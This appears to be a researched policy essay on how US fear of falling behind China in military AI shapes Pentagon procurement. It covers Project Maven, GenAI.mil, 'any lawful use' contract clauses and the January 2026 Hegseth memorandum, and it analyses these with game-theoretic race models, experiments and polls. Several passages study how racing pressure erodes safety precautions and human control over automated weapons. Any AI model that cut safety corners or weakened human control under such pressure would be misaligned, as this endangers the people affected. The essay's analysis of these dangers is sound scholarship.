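# The fear of losing the military AI lead to China, and its effect on how the United States buys AI

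## What the fear is about and how the Pentagon came to buy AI from private firms

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) gets its most advanced AI from a handful of American companies. Officials often defend this arrangement, and their haste in buying, by citing rivals, especially China. They argue that China will overtake the United States in military use of AI unless the Pentagon moves faster. They give the same reason for removing the limits that the companies place on how armed forces may use their products.

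This reasoning is a case of the race argument, which holds that a rival's progress makes delay or restraint more dangerous than haste. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the US Army corps that passed AI-assisted target data to Ukraine in 2022, gave the journalist Katrina Manson a fatalistic version: "Your adversaries are going to choose for you". Manson's 2026 book is a history of Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program. In a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) notes that China is the adversary in mind throughout.

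The fear is more about military use of AI than about its invention. Military integration of AI means putting it to work in planning, intelligence, targeting or logistics, and a country can invent a lot of AI without integrating much of it.

### The race argument, claim by claim

Officials seldom lay the argument out in full. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Future wars will go to the side that uses AI better.
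2. China is putting AI into its forces quickly.
3. The American lead is small.
4. Only private companies can supply the best models.
5. So the government must accept dependence on those companies, buy quickly, and refuse contract terms that would slow it down.

Dependence here means that the government cannot replace a supplier without a serious loss of time or capability. Any of the first four claims could be true while the others are false, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

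Senior officers hardly dispute that AI will matter in the next war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in March 2026 that he had yet to meet a three- or four-star officer who doubted it, as GovCon Wire reported. But Stanley was describing opinions, and his job is to spread AI through the department, so operations are better evidence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Maven's software with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before. The gain in speed looks real, but striking more targets in a day doesn't necessarily win a war, and a campaign against Iran is weak evidence about a war with China.

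The standard American source on how fast China is moving is the Pentagon's yearly report to Congress. The latest edition, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), states that China continues to accelerate its development of military AI and expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The Pentagon has a stake in this assessment, since a larger threat supports a larger budget. Chinese military purchase notices, and articles in which Chinese officers discuss their own forces' weaknesses, offer a partial check. They show what units want to buy and what officers think, but they don't prove that a system works.

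The claim that the American lead is small rests mostly on comparisons of models. In the same report, the Pentagon judged that Chinese progress on large language models in 2024 narrowed the gap with the leading American ones, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Test scores can support a judgment like that, but they can't show which army makes better use of the AI it has.

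The claim about private companies is currently the hardest to dispute. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts how government planners dictated the terms on which industry produced weapons during the Second World War. By the end of the 1970s, the government was increasingly handing technology development to contractors, and in the following decades it shed much of its own capacity to build and maintain systems. The claim is true today partly because of these decisions, and it doesn't establish what a government could build for itself with ten years and a budget.

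The conclusion combines three demands that don't obviously belong together. One can accept every premise and still reject dependence on suppliers. Robert Dees, a retired major general, argued in *A retired general's warning* (Dees, 2026) that America cannot fight an AI arms race on technology it does not control, though others use the race to justify that dependence. The demands also conflict, because a buyer who cannot replace a supplier is badly placed to refuse the supplier's terms. Contracts and court rulings provide evidence of how this has worked in practice. Formal models of races and bargaining address the more basic question of whether a state that believes its rival is close behind has reason to hurry at all. The argument also leaves out the possibility that both states agree to slow down, which the record of American and Chinese diplomacy can help assess.

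### Two kinds of lead

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating a lead in AI models and a lead in military use of AI as the same thing. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A country's model lead is how far ahead its best models are of another country's, measured in time. A military's integration lead is how far ahead it is of another military in using AI in its forces, also measured in time.

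At the start of 2025, American companies made the world's leading AI models, but the Pentagon had integrated them very little. About 80,000 people there used generative AI, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). That is under 3% of the department's roughly three million personnel. Most of what they used, Mazol said, was "homebrew" software from the Air Force's research laboratory and similar places. His superior Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, has made the same complaint about the department's past. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) summarizes that complaint as a history of under-deploying AI.

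Mazol's example covers only generative AI, and the military had by then been using another kind, Maven's image-recognition software, for years. Mazol also counted only the American side, so the low number doesn't show that China was any better at integrating AI.

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), call modernizing with AI and related technologies "intelligentization". Pentagon analysts, in a passage that appears in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, wrote that China expects the next revolution in military affairs to come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing. If they are right, Chinese planners care about leading in integrating AI at least as much as leading in AI models.

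China's policy for moving civilian inventions into military use is military-civil fusion, which draws civilian firms and universities into military modernization. The Pentagon's analysts hold that it brings steady academic and commercial support to military research and gives the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate" private breakthroughs, as quoted by DefenseScoop. People who cite the policy as proof of Chinese speed tend to overlook that having this opportunity does not mean the PLA has a working system.

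The United States acquires military AI mostly through contracts with private companies. An AI company normally sets a usage policy that limits what customers may do with its models. The policy might, for example, forbid their use in weapons that fire without human approval. An "any lawful use" clause overrides the policy and lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. The only limits on use are then those set by Congress and the courts, and where they have set none, the company's rule no longer applies. The Department of War (2026) strategy memorandum, which Secretary Pete Hegseth issued that January, orders officials to write the clause into every contract for AI services.

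### From drone video to GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's present way of buying AI goes back to a Department of Defense memo of April 26, 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. In it, the deputy secretary, Robert Work, wrote that the department had to integrate AI better to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", and had to "move much faster". American drones were collecting far more video than analysts could watch, so he gave the new team the narrow first task of fielding software to pick out objects in the video. The team was to work in 90-day sprints.

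The drones were flying against the Islamic State, which was not a serious rival in AI. The race argument was there from the start, but the project's immediate purpose was to relieve overworked analysts in a counterterrorism campaign.

Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven until late 2021, was blunter. "We are in an AI arms race," he told a conference that summer, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. In the published account, he went on to say that the race was happening in industry, among the five big internet companies, though people quote the line as if it were about China. He also marvelled at the $36 billion that business had invested in AI the year before. At least part of his worry was that the military was falling behind Google. He said that nobody sold a finished system of the kind the government needed,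 and that the only way to put one together was "with commercial partners alongside us".

The early product was poor. Before Work approved the project, one of Cukor's colleagues had paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 for a demonstration in which a white dot appeared on the screen whenever the software detected a certain object. Kraus, following Manson, writes that the team met its deadline and had algorithms running in Somalia by the end of 2017, but special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. Later versions helped more, and during one raid the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong. Fielding the software quickly did not make it militally useful, although the experience in Somalia may have improved the later versions.

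Google was one of the companies working on Maven, under an 18-month contract that began in September 2017. Many of its employees objected when they found out. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported that about 4,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive in April 2018 saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". At least a dozen resigned. On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). Google then published principles that included a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but it dropped that promise less than seven years later.

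Accounts differ slightly on who took over Google's work. Toh and Mullins write that Palantir, a data-analytics company, quickly took over the contract, and that Microsoft, Amazon and the computer-vision firm Clarifai were also involved after Google left. Kraus writes that another company, which he does not name, kept Google's own algorithms running for Maven until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. In both accounts the project survived. By the definition above, the Pentagon did not depend on Google in 2018, because it could replace the company without losing much time. But it had now lost one supplier to a staff revolt and another to a corporate takeover, for reasons unrelated to how well the software performed.

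Palantir, whose business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, gained the most. With Maven's backing, it built what became the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that gathers data and proposes options or targets to a human commander. CSIS reports that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion by May 2025. In November 2024, Palantir also announced a partnership to bring Claude, the language model made by the AI company Anthropic, onto classified networks, where no other frontier company had yet deployed one.

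The following summer, the Pentagon began buying directly from the frontier companies, and on a larger scale. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. (The office is now called the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).) A ceiling is the most the government may spend, so the companies may have received less than the $800 million total.

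In the notice, CDAO (2025) called this a "commercial-first approach", and the office's chief, Doug Matty, justified it as a way to keep a strategic advantage over adversaries. The office had issued the awards under its own buying authority and presented their speed as an achievement. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon had not specified which missions the work would support. Albon also noted that xAI's chatbot Grok had recently made a series of racist and antisemitic comments after an update.

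On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to its whole workforce. The first was Gemini from Google, which had withdrawn from drone video work in 2018. Google Cloud (2025) described Gemini as the first enterprise AI on a platform for three million people. Michael said in the Department of War's release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), that there was "no prize for second place in the global race for AI dominance". The word China does not appear in that release, the July notice or Work's 2017 memo. All three mention rivals or a race, but they also include ordinary reasons to buy software, such as saving analysts' time, so they are weak evidence that fear of China in particular caused the purchases.

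Talk of a race with China did not always speed up deployment, either. In December 2025, officials promised that Grok would be on the Pentagon's generative AI platform in early 2026. It arrived on August 31, together with OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

The workforce still adopted AI quickly. By September 2026, Mazol said, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but either is a huge rise from 80,000. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon is now adopting AI faster and on a larger scale than most large private companies. However, much of this use is office work, and the number of users is little evidence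 of how much the military uses AI for planning or targeting, where an integration lead over the PLA would matter most.

The Pentagon had far less choice on classified networks. When it fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 over an "any lawful use" clause, it had no other model ready to replace Claude. CSIS quotes Michael as saying afterwards, "We were single-threaded on one vendor." He explained that connecting another company's model to those networks took a lot of work.

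## Models of racing and of bargaining with suppliers

The race argument says that the United States should hurry because China is close behind. Political scientists and game theorists have studied this kind of inference for decades, often in the context of battleships and nuclear weapons. Their models show what else has to be true before a close rival becomes a good reason to cut corners, but they can't establish how close China is.

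### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thought they were half right, but had overlooked that the British navy already threatened Germany's colonies and trade.

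Jervis analyzed the problem with two simple games, in which each of two states either holds back or arms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state most prefers to arm while the other holds back, followed by mutual restraint, mutual arming, and holding back alone. Arming is therefore the better choice whatever the other state does, so if they play once, both arm and get their third choice. In the Stag Hunt, both states most prefer mutual restraint and would arm only out of fear that the other will. Jervis argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated indefinitely resembles the Stag Hunt, because each state would give up the option to arm if the other did too. Which game the United States and China are in depends on what their leaders want, which can't be determined from the theory.

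In Jervis's account, the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it held back while its rival armed. A state that could survive being behind for a while can wait to see what its rival does. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was about how much harm falling behind would do. Opponents of a crash program thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Advocates thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps could have disagreed about the program even if they had agreed on every estimate of Soviet progress. With military AI, too, the harm from being second for a year matters as much as the chance of it happening.

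Leaders also act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual vulnerability, and Jervis thought that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes restraint even harder. One of his footnotes quotes a British army memo from 1903 about extending a railway toward the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both do. Being the only side without a railway was by far the worst outcome, so he favored building. He didn't mention the case in which neither builds, and officials who make the race argument usually leave out the equivalent case too.

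*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* gives two conditions that ease the dilemma: defense has the advantage over attack, and defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Military AI mostly fails to meet the second condition, because software that sorts drone video to protect a base can also sort it to pick targets, and a foreign government can't use satellites to count software as it can ships.

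### A race with numbers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. It has three main ingredients:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
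- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

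The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own, and all *n* teams have chosen safety *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the risk of disaster is now higher by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that value is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

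With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5. If one team cut safety by a further 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. That would add 0.005 to its expected payoff, but the extra risk would subtract 0.005, so neither team makes the cut. The probability of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. It would be 0.5 if both chose complete safety, so they are in much the same trap as Jervis's two states. If enmity falls to 0.5, the formula gives a safety level of 1 and the risk disappears.

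The same μ of 1 gives these disaster probabilities in the paper's other cases:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More rivals raise the risk because each team becomes less likely to win, and so has less to lose by skimping on safety. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win.

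The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its lead over the runner-up, Δ, limits how safe it can be. If the leader's safety level is *s* and enmity is *e*, a runner-up that lets the leader win gets *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of avoiding disaster. The leader is secure only if the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking, so its safety level can be at most Δ/*e*. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.8 can keep its disaster risk down to 20%, while one ahead by 0.1 runs a risk of 90%. In this model, the leader gives up precautions because it knows its lead is small.

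I would not carry that over to governments too quickly.

The table shows that at lower enmity, two teams that know everything are safer than two that know only their own strength. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) point out from earlier models that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and raise the risk, while a state that learns it is far behind may drop out and lower it. The United States would be making the first mistake if it overestimated Chinese progress.

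The model also assumes one race with one winner. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy whatever the leader does. Their best example is that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. They concede that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft, have given their owners a lead for decades, and that AI able to improve itself might do the same, though they doubt it. If first place is temporary, there is less reason to take risks for it, but even a temporary lead could matter a great deal if a war started while it lasted.

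### Whether a close race is the dangerous one

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that the danger of a small lead depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. In its model, states decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to minimize its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds off on deploying unless it catches up, so closing the gap increases the danger. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

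An example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a disaster would do the laggard 10 units of harm and losing the race would do it 2. If it waits, it is sure to lose. If it gambles, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing anyway. The average harm from gambling is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, which is more than the 2 from waiting, so it waits. Now suppose hostility raises the harm from losing to 6. Waiting then does 6 units of harm and gambling does 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 on average, so the laggard gambles. But if it is so weak that the gamble wins only 5% of the time, and the chance of disaster is still 10%, the average harm from gambling is 1 + 5.1 = 6.1 and it goes back to waiting.

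If the United States pulls further ahead of China, it could persuade Chinese leaders to hold back, or it could make a capable competitor desperate. The outcome depends on hostility and on how far behind China really is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns people who work on safety that when neither side is yet deploying the riskiest technology, making it safer can tempt them to deploy it, which can cancel or even reverse the benefit.

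### Scharre's objection

Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at CNAS, rejects the premise that there is an AI arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two roughly comparable powers to increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of pressure from each other and not for domestic reasons. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while in an arms race it grows by more than 10% and sometimes by as much as 25%. Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the other conditions, but he thinks military AI does not meet the spending condition. Bloomberg Government put American defense spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget.

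Wallace's test concerns growth rates, and this figure is a share of the budget, so the two can't be compared directly. But doubling that spending in a single year would have added only 0.7% to the Pentagon's whole budget, far below Wallace's threshold. The estimate is old and covers only American spending. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described the contest as an "adoption competition" over which military's culture can take up the technology. In the terms used here, that is a contest over the integration lead.

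The objection is to the label, and Scharre still sees a danger. He describes a security dilemma in which fear of a rival can push armed forces to skip tests. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the program's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor, so while the Osprey is good evidence that haste can kill people, it is no evidence that rivals cause the haste.

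Bureaucratic slowness offers little protection against inadequate testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. But commanders have their own reason to test weapons, because they want ones that work and that they can control.

Scharre also worries about the speed of war. Robert Work, who later launched Project Maven, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if a competitor's fully automated weapons could make decisions faster than its own, even if those decisions were bad. Each side might hand more decisions to machines to keep up, and both could end up with less control and no advantage. Scharre compares this to poison gas in the First World War, when German fears about French gas research helped introduce a weapon that added to the suffering on both sides without giving either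 much advantage.

He advises governments to stop talking about an AI arms race, since such talk may encourage others to take shortcuts. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that race talk can create the security dilemma it is meant to describe, because each side reads the other's investment as a sign of aggression. Their argument is plausible, but they don't measure how much of either country's investment comes from the talk.

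### Experiments and surveys

The closest thing to a laboratory test is Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a race online in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game ran for at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out their earnings. This risk rose the more often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

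The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players did not. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The findings that support the race models came from analyses the researchers chose afterwards. The most robust finding was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe right after their opponent had done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being ahead was associated with less Unsafe play, but the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

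Every player faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without one. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a military AI accident could hurt many others. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits and caution that their results show associations rather than cause and effect.

Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported on a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Opinion shifted when pollsters asked respondents to suppose that another country was developing them, and Gallup described support as conditional on other nations going first.

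*AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans, found a similar effect when respondents were told that rivals were already developing lethal AI weapons. Support also rose when they were told that allies were doing so. Fear of an enemy can't easily explain the effect of learning about allies, and some respondents may have thought a weapon was more acceptable if other countries were building it. Competition from other countries made no difference to support for global limits on such weapons.

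Polls about safety rules give different results. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of American adults want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, while 9% would put speed first. Their question didn't mention a rival, but a majority of voters still preferred stricter rules when one was mentioned, even if the United States might lose its lead, according to the April 2026 survey in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. These polls are about AI in general. None included a question about whether people would accept a less tested weapon because China had one, and none surveyed the officials who make that choice. People may well want AI weapons because a rival has them and still want those weapons to be safe.

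### Bargaining with a supplier

The race models treat a state as a single actor that picks its own level of safety, but the Pentagon has to negotiate part of that choice with the companies that make the AI models. Jervis noted that countries that aren't self-sufficient try to secure their wartime supplies, and cited this as part of the reason for Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. When a government depends on a software company, the problem is instead that the company can attach conditions.

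The numbers in this example are illustrative. Accepting a supplier's terms for a model would mean a loss of 5 units for the government, perhaps because the supplier's usage policy rules out some military uses. Each month without the model would mean a loss of 2 units. The government therefore accepts the terms if finding a replacement would take six months, a loss of 12, but refuses them if it would take only one month, a loss of 2. The break-even point is two and a half months.

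Greater fear of China makes each month without the model seem more dangerous. It can also make the supplier's terms seem worse, because a limit on military use looks more harmful when war seems closer.

| Situation | Cost per month without the model | Cost of the terms | Six months to replace | One month to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little fear | 2 | 5 | Refusal costs 12: accept | Refusal costs 2: refuse |
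| Fear raises only the monthly cost | 4 | 5 | Refusal costs 24: accept | Refusal costs 4: refuse |
| Fear doubles both costs | 4 | 10 | Refusal costs 24: accept | Refusal costs 4: refuse |
| Fear mostly raises the cost of the terms | 3 | 20 | Refusal costs 18: refuse | Refusal costs 3: refuse |

When the monthly cost doubles, the most that a hard-to-replace supplier can demand rises from 12 to 24. For a supplier the government can replace in a month, it rises from 2 to 4. The model therefore predicts that fear strengthens a sole supplier's bargaining position but does little for a supplier that is easily replaced.

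The last row is the exception. If fear makes the terms themselves look intolerable, the government may refuse even a supplier it can't quickly replace, despite serious harm to itself. This is more likely with limits on use than with a high price, since a price doesn't become more dangerous as war approaches. Fear might therefore help a sole supplier charge more but do much less to protect its safety terms.

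Fear also gives the government a reason to keep a second supplier ready. Suppose a backup costs 3 units and cuts the replacement time from six months to one. With little fear, the government puts the harm of accepting the current supplier's terms at 5 units and the harm of a month's delay at 2, so accepting the terms is as bad as buying the backup and waiting a month. If fear doubles both harms but not the price of the backup, accepting the terms does 10 units of harm, while the backup and the delay total 7. Fear could therefore reduce dependence on the current supplier over time, if the government buys the backup before it needs it.

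The example leaves out the supplier's side. A company that needs government revenue may concede first, and a government can threaten a company as well as stop buying from it. Both possibilities matter in the 2026 dispute with Anthropic. That dispute and the time the Pentagon needs to replace its other AI suppliers provide a rough test of the prediction.

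## What American strategy papers and officials say

In the race models, a state that fears a close rival often takes fewer precautions. Since 2018, American officials have published a series of strategy papers that describe China and set out how much precaution the officials want. The papers are good evidence of what officials ordered and of the reasons they were willing to give in public, but they are much weaker evidence about China, because most of the intelligence behind them remains secret.

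### Four papers, 2018 to 2025

The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy is classified, but officials released a summary in February 2019. The Department of Defense wrote in the summary that other countries, "particularly China and Russia", were making significant investments in military AI that threatened to erode American advantages. The day before the release, President Trump issued an executive order on AI that did not name China. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) treated the summary as a stark warning about a Chinese threat, which fits the summary's tone, though the quoted sentence also names Russia.

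The department described American companies and universities as the leaders in AI and promised to make it easier for them to work with the military. It cited as a model the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology and typically awarded contracts in less than 90 days. It did not ask companies to give up their own limits on military use, although Google had announced eight months earlier that it would leave Project Maven. In the summary's long section on ethics and safety, the department promised to fund research into AI that has fewer accidents and can explain its outputs. It also promised an open dialogue with other countries about AI safety to reduce the chance of misperception and accidents, which in Jervis's terms was an attempt to ease the security dilemma while building up its own military AI.

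The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, was gloomier. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, who had launched Maven. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduces the commission's 2021 final report, Schmidt and Work wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications, and they wanted the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The report's chapter on the competition with China, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, is more measured. It says that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, but that the gap was closing quickly and China had a reasonable chance of overtaking within the decade. Those indexes measured the development of AI, which is closer to the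 model lead than to the integration lead.

Business executives sat on the commission, and their industry stood to gain from the $40 billion it recommended for federal AI research and development. But Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would have the resources for the biggest breakthroughs. They wanted the government to support a wider range of developers, partly through shared access to cloud computing.

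In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the NSCAI judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures were good enough to keep autonomous weapons safe and lawful, and it did not treat such rules as a handicap. It found "little evidence" that rivals had equally rigorous procedures. In China's case, that could mean safeguards don't exist or are kept secret. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. Yet it wanted both countries to promise that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and it thought such a promise could be stabilizing even though nobody could verify it.

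President Biden joined speed and safety in one phrase in October 2024. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he warned that unless the government acted with "responsible speed" and in partnership with industry and others, it risked losing ground to "strategic competitors". He credited the United States with a head start, and noted that much of the necessary expertise and computing power was in private hands. His orders on safety were specific:

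- The government's AI Safety Institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release.
- Officials were to write a list of prohibited uses.
- "High impact" uses would need a minimum set of safeguards, including testing, human oversight and continued monitoring.

Agencies could waive the safeguards through a process that weighed them against the mission's needs. Biden also wanted faster purchasing with "appropriate checks" for safety, and simpler procedures so that inexperienced companies could compete.

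*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump White House published in July 2025, is the most explicit about racing. It opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. The plan calls for freeing private companies from red tape, and says that slow adoption by large organizations holds AI back more than any shortage of models. It also tells the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep updating a comparison of how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools in their national security establishments. That comparison would come close to measuring the integration lead, though it would presumably be classified.

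The plan is more cautious than its opening suggests. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as archived by AGORA, acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models "are poorly understood", which makes the models hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. It calls on the Pentagon to keep refining its guidance on responsible AI and to secure priority access to private computing resources in a national emergency, a sensible precaution because the government depends on data centers it does not own. The plan mentions China in its passages on electricity and international standards, but not in its section on military adoption.

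### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

In his six-page strategy memorandum to the Pentagon's senior leaders, Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven projects as examples for the rest of the department. One is developing AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and another is GenAI.mil.

Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins", and that for the Department of War "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no estimate of either risk. Speed also wins in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but a winner that has skimped on safety may cause a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Hegseth's rule would be right if moving slowly were very harmful and failures were small and easy to fix. Those conditions may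 well hold for software that summarizes documents, but this is much less obvious for software that proposes targets.

It is also unclear what he meant by "alignment", which the memorandum does not define. AI researchers use the word for making a model do what its developers or users intend, and most readers have taken the sentence that way. But the sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates, so he could have meant agreement among the Pentagon's offices.

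Hegseth wrote that the military must "build on its lead" over its adversaries in integrating AI, and dated that lead to Trump's first term. He offered no evidence for the lead. His claim seems to conflict with Emil Michael's complaint that the Pentagon had under-used AI, though both could be true if China had used it even less.

The memorandum's public text mentions "adversaries" and "the enemy" but never names China. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* described the memorandum as partly a response to China's military buildup, and as a way to counter adversaries who do not operate under the same constraints. The link to China's buildup is a reasonable guess, but nothing in the public text matches the remark about constraints. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which may well be more specific.

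Most of the orders came with deadlines:

| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Each service chief and combatant commander names an officer to lead AI integration | 30 days (February 8) |
| Each part of the department submits a plan for hiring AI talent | 60 days (March 10) |
| The AI office sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" | 90 days (April 9) |
| Officials put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services | 180 days (July 8) |
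| The seven projects give their first demonstrations | Six months (July 9) |
| The newest models reach users | Within 30 days of each public release |

The last order has the largest effect on which companies win contracts. Hegseth made the ability to deliver new models within 30 days "a primary procurement criterion" because he did not want the department working with models that were months or years old. Only companies that keep releasing frontier models can do well on that criterion, so it favors the few firms the Pentagon already depends on. It also leaves the military at most 30 days for its own testing.

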